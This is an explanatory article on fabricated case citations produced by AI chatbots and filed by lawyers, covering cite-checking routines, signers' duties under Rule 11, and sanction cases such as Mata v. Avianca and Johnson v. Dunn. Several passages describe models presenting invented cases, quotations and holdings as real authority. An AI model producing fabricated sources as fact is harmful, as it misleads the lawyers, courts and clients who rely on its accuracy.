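# Fabricated citations that passed review by large law firms and expert witnesses

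## How citations in court papers are supposed to be checked

A fabricated citation refers to a case, quotation or article that does not exist, or gives invented identifying details. Fabricated citations were rare in American courts before 2023. Then lawyers, and people representing themselves, began to draft court papers with AI language models, which sometimes present false content as fact, an error researchers call hallucination. The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which New York lawyers filed judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, identified more than 1,000 affected filings.

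Some fabricated citations reach court because a person without a lawyer trusts a chatbot and files what it writes. Those from large law firms, lawyers with decades of practice and academics hired as expert witnesses are harder to explain, because several trained people had read the documents, or should have, before a judge did. Understanding what went wrong requires knowing how these readers were supposed to check the citations.

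### The parts of a citation

Lawyers support a statement of law by citing an authority: a case, a statute or some other source. Take the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a decision about who answers for a baseless court filing. A brief might cite it like this:

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a court paper must personally judge whether it is fit to file. *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, 493 U.S. 120, 126 (1989) (describing the signer's "personal, nondelegable responsibility").

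The names are the parties. "493 U.S. 120" means volume 493 of the *United States Reports*, the official series of Supreme Court decisions, starting at page 120. The number 126 is the pincite, the exact page that supports the point. The year follows, along with the name of the court if it is a lower court. The words in the last pair of brackets are a parenthetical, a short quotation or summary that shows the judge why the case matters. Many decisions never appear in a printed volume, so lawyers cite them by a database number such as 2019 WL 1396975. WL stands for Westlaw, a subscription service.

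A cite-check means opening each cited source to confirm that it exists, contains the quoted words and supports the point. Liu and colleagues describe this as a set of checks, one for each part of the citation. For *Pavelic*, the checker looks up 493 U.S. 120 to see whether a case by that name appears there. The checker then turns to page 126, finds the quoted words, and reads enough around them to be sure that the Court was stating its own view. Finally, the checker searches KeyCite or Shepard's, services that show whether later law has superseded a case.

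That last search matters for *Pavelic*, in which the Court also held in 1989 that a judge could sanction only the lawyer who signed, not the firm. A 1993 amendment reversed this, and under the current text, reprinted in *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions* (2025), a firm shares responsibility in all but exceptional circumstances. A brief that cited *Pavelic* to protect a law firm would be wrong about the law, even with the right page and an accurate quotation from a real case.

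Looking up a volume and page takes about a minute, but reading enough of an opinion to judge whether it supports a particular sentence can take much longer. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 citations from 323 federal appeals briefs, or about 87 per brief. Checking that many at five minutes each would take more than seven hours. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers in Pompeii* (2026) describes a hypothetical lawyer who uses AI to cut six hours of research to thirty minutes, then spends ten hours checking and correcting the citations. Nobody measured those figures, but they are the right order of magnitude. TypeLaw's *Research*, a page from a company that sells brief-formatting software, estimates that drafting, formatting and editing a complex brief takes 20 to 40 hours or more.

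CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit, could not resolve about a tenth of the citations that Liu and colleagues extracted, mostly because these were numbers from the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. A failed search on CourtListener is therefore weak evidence that a citation is fabricated. Large firms subscribe to the commercial databases, so they cannot cite lack of access as a reason for not checking.

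### Where a false citation comes from

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Citations follow a regular format of two names, a volume, an abbreviation, a page, a court and a year, so a model learns the format easily. Whether it also learns the correct number for a particular case depends largely on how often the two appeared together in its training text. For a landmark decision they appeared thousands of times, but for an obscure trial-court ruling they may have appeared once or not at all. In the latter case, the model continues with something that fits the format, such as a plausible surname and a volume from roughly the right decade. This basic process does not include looking up the case. Some legal research tools do search a database before they answer, which reduces wrong answers without eliminating them, according to Taranukhin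 and Shwartz (2026) in *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate legal AI.

The wording of a prompt can worsen the problem of fabricated citations. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) describes a Kansas patent case, *Lexos Media v. Overstock.com*, in which the prompt told ChatGPT to take the role of a judge and write an order denying a motion, with case-law support for a stated proposition. The output cited a real case and attributed invented statements to it. Such an answer fits the argument so well that a busy lawyer probably won't distrust it, even though the perfect fit is a good reason for suspicion.

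Lawyers made citation errors long before AI, but of a different kind. In appeals briefs filed before 2022, Liu and colleagues found "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* and volume 624 instead of 642. A reader can usually work out which case the writer meant. But an invented case does not exist, so a reader who assumes the citation has a typing error will keep looking for it.

### Five kinds of false citation

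Liu and colleagues sorted the errors into five types and tested how well AI systems catch each one. They took 1,000 excerpts from real appeals briefs, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written summaries of what cases had decided. Six AI systems with search tools then checked a portion of this material. The last column gives the share of false passages that the weakest and strongest systems each found.

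| Type | Example | What exposes it | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", cited in Nevada by a litigant without a lawyer | Searching for the case | 58–100% |
| Mismatched name | *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, cited with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Comparing the name with the case that opens | 49–100% |
| Wrong pincite | Page 511 in place of page 514 (a planted error) | Opening the page | 4–53% |
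| Misquotation | *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court case, with a sentence that does not appear in it | Searching the opinion for the words | 31–95% |
| Misrepresented content | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real Pennsylvania case, cited for a rule on defamation that it does not contain | Reading the opinion | 46–83% |

These scores are for software, and the order of difficulty would be different for a lawyer. The AI systems failed to catch wrong page numbers largely because free databases often lack the printed pagination, but anyone with Westlaw can open the page. Misrepresented content is hard for both to catch because the checker has to read and understand the opinion. False alarms were also common. GPT-5, a 2025 model that found the largest share of errors overall, was right in only about 41% of the passages it flagged.

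An invented case is the easiest error to catch for anyone who runs a search, but a reader who doesn't run one has to rely on memory. Newer models have made invented cases harder to spot that way. Liu and colleagues found that the cases cited by early ChatGPT models were mostly famous ones, with a median of more than 500 later citations each. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the median was as low as 105. An experienced litigator might notice an unfamiliar name among a field's landmark cases, but nobody knows all the minor ones, so an unfamiliar name among them doesn't seem suspicious.

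A search does not catch every error. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. The rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals, but another part of it allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer of "30 days" would cite a real, relevant source and still be wrong. Their list of similar failures includes citing a dissent as if it were the law. This could happen with Justice Marshall's dissent in *Pavelic*, which argued that judges should be free to sanction firms.

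### From first draft to filing

In a large firm, an associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner, usually does the research and writes the first draft. A partner revises it, sometimes several times, and the client may comment. Near the end, someone checks the citations, a step called the cite-check. Manifestly's *Legal Citation Checklist*, a template from a software vendor, gives an idea of the convention. It has a paralegal or junior associate work through 21 steps before filing and a senior lawyer sign off. The template doesn't show how closely any given firm follows such a routine.

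Lawyers also have informal ways of marking what still needs checking. JD Supra's *Adopt a Consistent Cite-Checking Approach* suggests leaving an unchecked case name without italics, putting the citation in colour, or leaving the pincite blank. This works as long as a person types in each citation. AI output can already include the italics, pincite and parenthetical, so an unchecked citation looks checked to a colleague who relies on these marks.

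Citations added after the cite-check can also go unchecked. The check covers only the draft as it stood that day. If a partner adds a paragraph the next evening, someone has to remember to check its citations, and the last hours before a deadline are already busy. TypeLaw's founder, a former lawyer, recalls preparing the tables that list a brief's authorities late at night under deadline pressure.

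A finished brief ends with a signature block, which lists the lawyers who answer for its contents, often from more than one firm. A lawyer from another state generally needs the court's permission to appear in a single case, and many courts also require a local lawyer to join. Local counsel can be held responsible for a brief even if they wrote none of it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovky*, an Oregon dispute over a family winery, the court ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to pay $95,000 of the other side's fees because of fake citations, and the New York State Bar Association reports that local counsel's share was 15%.

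An expert declaration, a specialist's written opinion signed under penalty of perjury, is prepared and checked differently. Counsel picks the expert, explains the issues and commonly comments on drafts. In some cases counsel's office writes the first draft from conversations with the expert, who then corrects and signs it. Lawyers read the declaration mainly for its argument and its fit with the case. The scientific references fall within the expert's field, so a lawyer has reason to assume that a professor's footnotes are sound.

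### Who has to answer for it

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most papers in federal civil cases and requires at least one lawyer to sign each paper by name. A lawyer who signs, files or later argues for a paper certifies that its legal contentions have a basis in law, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances." Rule 26(g) requires a similar certification for papers in discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence.

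Neither text tells a lawyer to open every cited case, so what counts as reasonable is open to argument. The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter about delegation. It held in *Pavelic* that the signer cannot leave it to a trusted subordinate or a partner to judge whether a paper is fit to file, because by signing, the signer represents that they personally applied their own judgment. Lawyers call this a nondelegable duty, meaning that it stays with the signer even when someone else did the work.

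The Court spoke of the signer's own judgment, which is hard to reconcile with how large firms operate. A partner who signs a brief with 87 citations has rarely read all 87 opinions, and clients would not pay for that. It is hard to see how a lawyer exercises judgment about an authority without having looked at it, or at least having asked who did, so it may not be enough for the signer to leave the checking to others and take the blame if they fail.

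State rules of professional conduct add duties of competence, candour and supervision. The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states follow, applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). Under that opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the AI tools they use, and how much they need to check the output depends on the tool and the task. Managing lawyers should set clear policies on AI and make sure staff are trained.

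Courts have enforced the duty to supervise. In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect* (2026), a New York judge fined a junior lawyer and the supervising lawyer $1,000 each over an AI-generated brief and ordered their firm to pay $8,000 in fees and expenses. A policy alone may not help much. The New York State Bar Association also recounts *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi case in which an associate and two supervisors had attended a course on AI ethics. After fake citations were discovered, the firm restricted its lawyers to one approved tool, and the associate broke that policy too. At least ten of the associate's filings contained hallucinations.

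For experts, the main safeguards are the oath and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony. Carlton Fields' *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023* explains that, since that month, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's conditions. These include sufficient facts or data and a reliable application of reliable methods. The rule does not specifically require anyone to look up the expert's references.

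### What the court record can show

Most of what outsiders know about these failures comes from orders to show cause. A judge who suspects a fabricated citation issues this order, which requires the lawyers to explain, usually under oath, why they should not be sanctioned. Their answers can be detailed enough to include who opened which draft on which evening.

These accounts also come from people trying to limit the damage to their careers, some of whom have made false statements. The junior lawyer in *Cassata* at first denied using AI. In *Idehen v. Stoute-Phillip*, a New York landlord's lawyer admitted to using Microsoft Copilot without reading the cases, then blamed malware and a hacker for changing a correct draft, then went back to the first story. An admission that hurts the speaker deserves more trust than a statement that blames someone else. The *Billups* associate who told the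 court "I was lazy" had little to gain by inventing it. A partner's statement that a colleague had promised to check the citations needs support from an email or a saved draft.

Under Rule 26(b)(3), opponents ordinarily cannot obtain documents that a party's lawyers prepared for litigation. Even when a judge orders disclosure, the lawyers' mental impressions and legal theories stay protected. Rule 26(b)(4) extends similar protection to drafts of expert reports and to most communications between lawyers and the experts required to write those reports. Some firms in trouble choose to disclose their files, but they usually decide what to hand over.

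Sworn accounts can show how a check failed, but even completely candid ones cannot show how often checks fail, because courts do not hear about the checks that work. When a cite-check catches an invented case, the firm deletes the citation and files the brief.

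## Lawyers who signed without reading the authorities

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Steven Schwartz had been a litigator for about 30 years when he drafted the filing that made fabricated citations notorious. His client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz practised only in New York's state courts and was not licensed to appear in the federal court to which Avianca moved the case. His colleague Peter LoDuca became the lawyer of record, but Schwartz kept doing the work.

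Their firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its Fastcase subscription gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. He asked it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit on a claim, then to provide supporting case law, then to show him more cases. ChatGPT produced only excerpts of opinions, and Schwartz quoted from them.

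LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, 2023, under penalty of perjury. Judge Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* that LoDuca had read it for flow and large grammatical errors. He did not open any of the cases, and nothing suggests that he asked how Schwartz had found them. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, although he knew that Schwartz had no background in federal law and that the firm's research tools were limited.

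Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. In April, after searching for the cases himself, Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of the decisions. Schwartz attached ChatGPT's excerpts to an affidavit in LoDuca's name, and LoDuca signed that too after looking it over. One excerpt, from a supposed appeals decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts with the death of George Varghese and then turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. Castel thought reading the opening passages would have been enough to see that it was nonsense.

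Schwartz admitted the truth on May 25, after Castel had threatened LoDuca with sanctions. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to Mata and to every judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion. He also wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth in March or April.

Federal judges in New York who impose sanctions on their own initiative must find bad faith, which is more than carelessness. Castel found it in LoDuca's case partly because LoDuca had lied about being on vacation to get Schwartz more time. He also relied on the fact that LoDuca had signed without making any inquiry, though he reasoned that an inadequate inquiry might not amount to bad faith.

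### Two signers who never received the motion

Lack of access to a proper legal database partly explains *Mata*, but not *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a suit in the US District Court for the District of Wyoming over a hoverboard that allegedly caught fire. The ABA Journal's *No. 42 law firm by head count sanctioned over fake case citations* places the plaintiffs' main firm, Morgan & Morgan, among the largest in the country. Rudwin Ayala, the lead lawyer, had 15 years' experience, and his other filings in the case cited real decisions by their Westlaw numbers.

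In January 2025 Ayala drafted motions in limine, which ask a judge to keep certain evidence or wording out of a trial. He uploaded his draft to MX2.law, the firm's in-house AI tool, and told it to add federal case law from Wyoming, then to add more. He said he had never used AI this way before. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions did not exist.

The motions carried the electronic signatures of Ayala, T. Michael Morgan (his direct supervisor) and Taly Goody (the local counsel). Neither Morgan nor Goody had received the motions before Ayala filed them, and Morgan's only contribution had been to suggest barring the phrase "smoking shed". It is unclear how their signatures were added. Neither accused Ayala of signing for them without permission, and Judge Kelly Rankin held that it made no difference whether they had given him permission or had merely known that he signed for them.

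Walmart's side raised the possibility of AI use on January 29. The plaintiffs' lawyers apparently did not discover the problem until February 6, when Rankin ordered them to explain the citations. They withdrew the motions the next day, admitted what had happened and paid the other side's fees for responding. Rankin gave them credit for this. He fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. He did not sanction the firms, in part because Morgan & Morgan had trained its staff not to use the tool as Ayala did.

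### Whether lawyers may divide the work

Morgan's sworn *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause* (2025) contains the best defence of signing unread work that any of these lawyers offered. Morgan said that lawyers on a large case divide the work. He was responsible for overall strategy and for presenting the evidence at trial, while Ayala handled everything before trial, including research, drafting and filing. Goody sponsored the out-of-state lawyers and advised on local practice. Under this arrangement, Morgan said, it was normal that neither he nor Goody saw the motions. Ayala had top professional ratings, and the firm's regular reviews had raised no concerns about him. Morgan argued that nobody could reasonably have foreseen that such a lawyer would file a motion without making any effort to check its accuracy.

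Having three lawyers each read every case triples the reading time, and most of the repetition finds no errors. Rankin called the reliance on Ayala understandable. But Morgan said that he would have required full verification if he had known that AI was involved. The check therefore depended on a warning from Ayala, the person whose work needed checking, at a firm that had introduced its lawyers to an AI tool only two months earlier.

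Rankin wrote that making no inquiry could not be reasonable, however experienced the colleague, and that a lawyer who has not inquired should not sign. He did not say that every signer must repeat the research, and he wrote that if Morgan or Goody had made some inquiry, their conduct might have been a closer call. The lawyers could divide the work, but by signing, Morgan and Goody vouched for an inquiry they had not made. Rule 11 requires only one signature, so Morgan could have left his off. Goody, as local counsel, may have had less choice.

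Castel also accepted that good lawyers get help from juniors, contract lawyers and databases. He discussed an earlier New York case, *Braun*, in which an associate had signed a complaint that wrongly described the client as a shareholder. The judge imposed no sanction because the associate had relied on the client's sworn statement, a partner's communications with the client and the firm's own files, and nothing had suggested that these sources were false. LoDuca had no such excuse, since Avianca and then the court had questioned the cases.

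So a signer may rely on other people to some extent, but it is less clear how much a second signer has to do. If Morgan had asked Ayala whether he had opened every case on Westlaw, and Ayala had said yes, Morgan would have made an inquiry, and it would have taken a minute. Neither judge had to decide whether that would have been enough.

In England, a solicitor usually prepares the case and instructs a barrister, who drafts the legal argument. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) described how this arrangement failed at Haringey Law Centre, a charity. Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, signed a housing claim that cited five non-existent cases. She denied using AI for her research and never coherently explained where the citations came from. The law centre did not normally check barristers' citations, and its solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, had not imagined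 that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist.

The council's lawyer wrote twice to say that the cases could not be found. Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". Amadigwe changed "I" and "me" to "we" and told a paralegal to send it, so the law centre adopted an explanation that nobody there had checked. A judge ordered Forey and the centre to pay £2,000 each, and Sharp's court referred Forey and Amadigwe to their regulators. Sharp compared relying on someone else's AI research to relying on a trainee's work, and the lawyer has the same duty to check it.

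### Research from a client or an unnamed helper

Morgan had relied on a qualified colleague, but the solicitor in *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which Sharp's court decided in the same judgment, had relied on his client. Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million over a financing agreement. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, each filed a witness statement full of legal citations to oppose an extension of time for the banks. A court assistant listed 45 citations from the statements and from correspondence with the court. Eighteen of the cases did not exist, and many of the others did not contain the quoted words or support the point they were cited for.

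Al-Haroun said he had found the citations with public AI tools, legal search engines and other websites, and had complete confidence in them. Hussain admitted that he had used this research without verifying it. His own barrister told the court that a solicitor should never rely on a lay client's research, and Sharp called it extraordinary that the lawyer relied on the client for the law. She accepted that Hussain did not know the cases were fake. One of them bore the name of Mrs Justice Dias, the judge deciding the application, so it was unlikely to fool her. The court referred Hussain and his firm to the solicitors' regulator but did not start contempt proceedings.

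Something similar may have happened in *Couvrette*, the Oregon winery dispute. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles*, the plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations, and there was evidence that one of the clients may have helped generate them. The lawyers did nothing to verify them. The judge fined the lead lawyer $15,500 and, because the client seemed to share the blame, dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good, a much heavier penalty than any fine in these cases.

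The source of the citations in *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic* (2025), a case in the US Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama, is still unknown. Cassie Preston was senior counsel at Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, which has more than 1,600 lawyers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025). She represented Progressive Perfusion, a company that had supported heart surgery at the hospital and wanted its unpaid bills paid from Medicare money. Preston had taken the case for a close friend who owned the company. She had little bankruptcy experience and did not consult her firm's bankruptcy group.

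Judge Christopher Hawkins doubted Preston's authorities before any fake case appeared. At a hearing on July 8, 2025, she insisted that *Columbia Gas*, a decision about natural gas, was about Medicare. After she filed a motion to reconsider on July 29, Hawkins and two opposing parties each checked its citations. They found cases that did not exist, quotations that did not appear in the cited opinions, and real cases that did not support the point. Less than ninety minutes before the August 26 hearing, Preston filed two more papers with further errors, including a fabricated quotation from the motion that was now credited to a different case.

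Hawkins asked Preston whether anyone had used generative AI to prepare the motion. She said no, and that a younger lawyer had started it. She later admitted that this was untrue. She said that she had not used AI herself but knew that someone else had, and that this person was not an associate at the firm. She offered to explain further in private. The client's new lawyer then raised attorney-client privilege, and the private hearing covered only Preston's personal difficulties. Preston normally checked citations on Westlaw but had not done so this time. *Cassie Preston's Response to Order to Show Cause* gave no reason why the court should not sanction her.

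Hawkins publicly reprimanded Preston and withdrew her permission to appear in his court. To support his finding of bad faith, he cited *Versant Funding v. Teras Breakbulk*, a May 2025 decision in which a federal court in Florida penalized the filing of unchecked AI-generated citations. He did not sanction the firm, which had already paid the opposing parties the full $55,721.20 they had requested in fees. The firm's AI policy had required lawyers to verify AI output since June 2023, but the firm had no record that Preston had acknowledged the policy. A partner reviewed about 2,700 of her documents and found an AI-generated fake in another case.

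Gordon Rees then adopted a cite-checking rule that gives one answer to the question *Wadsworth* left open. Every lawyer must check the citations in a filing or confirm that another lawyer on the case has checked them. A signer who gets that confirmation complies with the firm's policy, though a judge might still ask for more.

### Local counsel

Local counsel often sign papers that a distant firm has written, and they may see them late. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, a Pennsylvania trademark dispute, Kearney (2026) explained that local lawyers who bring in outside counsel swear to ensure that those lawyers follow the court's rules. They are therefore promising to supervise outside counsel, which is hard to do without seeing the filings.

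Goody was local counsel in *Wadsworth* mainly in name, since her firm was in California and she had never appeared in another case in that Wyoming court. Rankin still fined her the same amount as Morgan, who supervised the drafter.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities. Two of them received $3,000 sanctions. The judge did not fine the third, the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

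The late delivery of the brief explains why local counsel did not check the citations, but it also means that he let the brief go to court knowing he had not had time to check it. The judge found a breach despite the late delivery, though the lateness and local counsel's willingness to take the blame may have affected the penalty.

A Mississippi judge made no such allowance in a case involving the City of Aberdeen. FindLaw reports that papers from both the city and its opponent cited cases that did not exist. All four lawyers, from inside and outside the state, had signed filings. The judge removed all four in June 2026, according to the Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*. One had testified that she did not know AI could invent sources, although by then a Louisiana bankruptcy court had sanctioned her over other filings with hallucinations.

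Some lawyers named on a filing may not have actually signed it. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, two lawyers named in a motion's signature block said they had not helped draft or file it.

### Whether experience came into play

One explanation for these cases is that nobody reviewed the citations, so the lawyers' experience could not help. This explanation fits the second signers well, since Morgan and Goody did not have the document and LoDuca read his for grammar.

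Rankin believed that a reader would have noticed problems with the fake citations in *Wadsworth*. They had no pincites, and they gave only a year where a citation copied from Westlaw or Lexis would show the full date. The motion also cited "Wyoming caselaw" on a question that federal law governs, which he thought experienced litigators should have found odd. He may well be right, but he already knew the citations were fake. The fake citations in *Mata* were more convincing. *Miller v. United Airlines* had a pincite, and *Martinez v. Delta Airlines* had a Westlaw number and an exact date. LoDuca would probably have missed those two if he had checked only the format.

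The explanation is less convincing for the people who prepared the citations. Schwartz looked up *Varghese* and could not find it. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished, on appeal, or hard to get. Castel did not believe everything Schwartz told him, but this part is plausible. After 30 years, a lawyer knows many innocent reasons why a search might miss a case, and a beginner might have been more worried. Like Preston, Schwartz had experience in the wrong field, and neither knew enough bankruptcy law to notice that the cases were suspiciously favorable.

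Experienced lawyers can also misunderstand chatbots. A solo practitioner with about 40 years' experience told the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of South Carolina that he had not verified AI-generated citations because he was in a hurry and had a naive understanding of the technology. The court imposed non-monetary sanctions.

LoDuca did not check the authorities because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, and Morgan did not because Ayala was a senior litigator with a good record. Both would probably have looked more closely at a first-year associate's draft.

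In *Al-Haroun*, a barrister apparently read the documents before the application was made and advised against making it. Hussain's side said he did not point out that the citations were fake. There is no note of his advice, and the parties disagreed about what it was. If Hussain's side is right, the barrister recognised that the argument was weak but either did not notice or did not mention that many of the cases supporting it were invented.

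## Citations added by a supervising partner: Johnson v. Dunn

LoDuca, Morgan and Goody each relied on the colleague who had written the document, but the drafter in *Johnson v. Dunn* relied on his supervising partner. The partner added fabricated citations while revising two motions, and the drafter, a lawyer below the rank of partner, filed them without checking the additions. Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama reconstructed the episode in her 51-page *Sanctions Order* (2025), using sworn declarations from all five lawyers named on the motions and their statements at a hearing.

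### The two motions

Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in Alabama, sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system. He alleged that nobody had protected him from repeated stabbings, according to ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings*. Dunn's lawyers came from Butler Snow, a firm of more than 400 lawyers. The state had paid the firm more than $40 million since 2020, as retired judge Ralph Artigliere notes in *When AI Policies Fail* (2025).

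William Lunsford led the firm's constitutional and civil rights group and had represented the prison department for more than 20 years. Matthew Reeves, also a partner, was his deputy and ran the individual prisoners' cases from day to day. William Cranford worked under both of them and wrote the first drafts.

The first motion asked for permission to question Johnson under oath, which federal rules require when the witness is in prison. The only dispute was whether he would testify in the first week of June or later, after receiving some documents. Cranford sent his draft to Reeves and Lunsford and copied in Daniel Chism, an associate. On May 7, 2025, Reeves returned it with four new citations in the second paragraph. He had asked ChatGPT for cases showing that discovery can go ahead while other discovery disputes are pending, and had not looked up any of the results. Cranford read the changes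 for grammar and typing errors, got Reeves's approval, and signed and filed the motion the same day. Lunsford was busy with other work and did not read it.

The second motion asked the judge to make Johnson answer written questions and hand over documents. Cranford sent out the draft at 11:43 a.m. on Saturday, May 10. Reeves returned it at about 2:45 on Sunday morning, having used ChatGPT again, this time for the point that general objections to a request carry no weight. Cranford checked for grammar and typing errors, as before, and sent a new version to both partners at 7:29 that evening. (Lunsford's declaration, as the order quotes it, dates this email May 18, but it must be from May 11 because Cranford filed the motion on May 12.) Lunsford replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. He had scanned the facts and the bold headings but had not reviewed the legal authorities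 in any detail. Cranford filed the motion at 4:21 p.m. on Monday.

The hour may help to explain why Reeves took a shortcut on the second motion, but more than 37 hours passed between his edit and the filing without anyone catching the result. The software marked Reeves's changes to the first motion in redline, so Cranford could see exactly which four citations he had never looked at.

### What a lookup of each citation returned

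Johnson's lawyers looked up the citations and reported the problem on May 15. Manasco then ran her own searches and got the same results. In the table, "F. App'x" stands for the *Federal Appendix*, a series of federal appeals decisions. The first four citations come from the first motion and the last from the second.

| Citation in the motion | What it was supposed to show | What a lookup returned |
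|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Baker*, 539 F. App'x 937 (2013) | Broad rights to discovery | That page belongs to *Williams v. Morahan*, which does not discuss discovery. A real *Baker* at 529 F. App'x 987 is about a criminal sentence. |
| *Kelley v. City of Birmingham*, 2021 WL 1118031 | A court refused to delay a deposition over unrelated discovery issues | The only case found under that name is a 1939 decision about a traffic offence. |
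| *Greer v. Warden, FCC Coleman I*, 2020 WL 3060362 | A court rejected a prisoner's request to delay a deposition | Nothing |
| *Wilson v. Jackson*, 2006 WL 8438651 | A court allowed the deposition of a prisoner and saw no reason for delay | The number opens *Douglas v. Ingram Barge Co.*, a maritime injury case. |
| *Williams v. Asplundh Tree Expert Co.*, 2006 WL 3343787 | General objections are not useful | A real case has that name and docket number, but no decision in it makes this point. |

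These errors are easy to spot when someone tries to open the source, but harder to see on the page. *Asplundh* had a real name and a real docket number, and the citation for *Baker* is a few digits off from that of a real case on an unrelated subject.

*Wilson* was supposedly a decision by the same Alabama federal court, granting the same kind of motion over the same objection. Lawyers who had defended the state's prisons for years might have wondered why they had never used it before. But it would have been a minor ruling, so not recognizing the name was only weak evidence that the case was fake.

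### Whoever adds an authority has verified it

Lunsford told the court that his group had a shared understanding that the lawyer who adds a legal authority makes sure it is accurate. Cranford said that when a partner sent back a draft, he put in the changes and checked them against the facts of the case, which he usually knew better than the partner did. He then corrected grammar and typos. He said he did not normally check citations that Reeves or Lunsford had added.

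This division of labour is sensible, since the person who finds a case has it open and can verify it most easily, but it gave a partner's additions less scrutiny than a junior's. Cranford's citations went to two supervisors who could question them, while Reeves's went to Cranford, whose task was to tidy the draft and file it. Lunsford said he would not have expected Cranford to review a senior lawyer's authorities. Nobody had forbidden it, but Cranford would have been doing work no one had asked for and might have seemed to be questioning his boss.

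Lunsford could have caught the false citation in the second motion, but he said he had not looked closely because Reeves had already reviewed the document. Reeves's review was a fair reason to trust the parts that Cranford had written, but the false citation was in a part that Reeves had written, which nobody had reviewed. Lunsford also said he trusted Cranford to incorporate a supervisor's edits correctly. Cranford did so, and those edits included the fake citation.

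The group's way of finding authorities made the habit look safe. Lunsford explained at the hearing that its cases repeatedly raised much the same law. When he or Reeves noticed that a draft lacked support for a point, they would usually add a citation from an earlier brief. They had worked that way for almost fifteen years. A citation from an old brief has normally been checked once, and an opponent has had the chance to attack it. Cranford therefore had some reason to assume that any citation a partner added was real, and a citation from ChatGPT looks the same as one from an old brief.

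The practice had risks even without AI, because a case that supported a motion in 2019 may no longer be good law or may not fit the new facts. Manasco concluded from Lunsford's description that Lunsford did not require his team to do or verify legal research for each case.

Lunsford's declaration called it "atypical" and "rare" for Reeves to add citations as a supervisor, but at the hearing he described many occasions when the two partners did so. He may have meant that new research was rare and reuse was common. But if it really was unusual for a partner to add a citation, Cranford had a reason to check it.

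The declaration also stated that in more than a decade, this was the only time Lunsford had known Reeves to add a citation without validating it. Manasco was unimpressed because Lunsford had not described any way he would have found out about other instances.

### The firm's AI policy

In June 2023, Butler Snow's general counsel emailed every lawyer in the firm to warn that a language model's output can look perfectly researched and still be entirely wrong. Lawyers could use such models only as a secondary research tool, with written permission from the head of their practice group and a full check of the results by traditional methods. In January 2025 the firm gave its lawyers CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw, under a policy that required the responsible lawyer to verify everything it produced. A committee was working on a more comprehensive policy. Some of the firm's lawyers had published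 articles about the misuse of AI in legal work, including Lynette Potter, whose name Cranford mistakenly put on the second motion although she had nothing to do with Johnson's case.

Reeves knew about the restrictions and admitted that he had ignored them. He would have needed permission from Lunsford, who said that no one had ever asked him for it.

At the hearing, Reeves said he had been using AI products since about March 2024. At first he asked ChatGPT about diets, family trips and colleges for his youngest son. Then he used it at work to find background on a witness and to survey publicly available prison policies. A mistake in any of these answers would probably have done little harm, and he could easily have missed it. After a year of this, it isn't surprising that he trusted the tool too much when he asked it for cases.

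Reeves also thought the proposition he wanted authority for was well established, Butler Snow (2025) explained in its first response to the court. A lawyer who wants a citation for a point he thinks is settled has less reason to read the case than one who is unsure of the answer.

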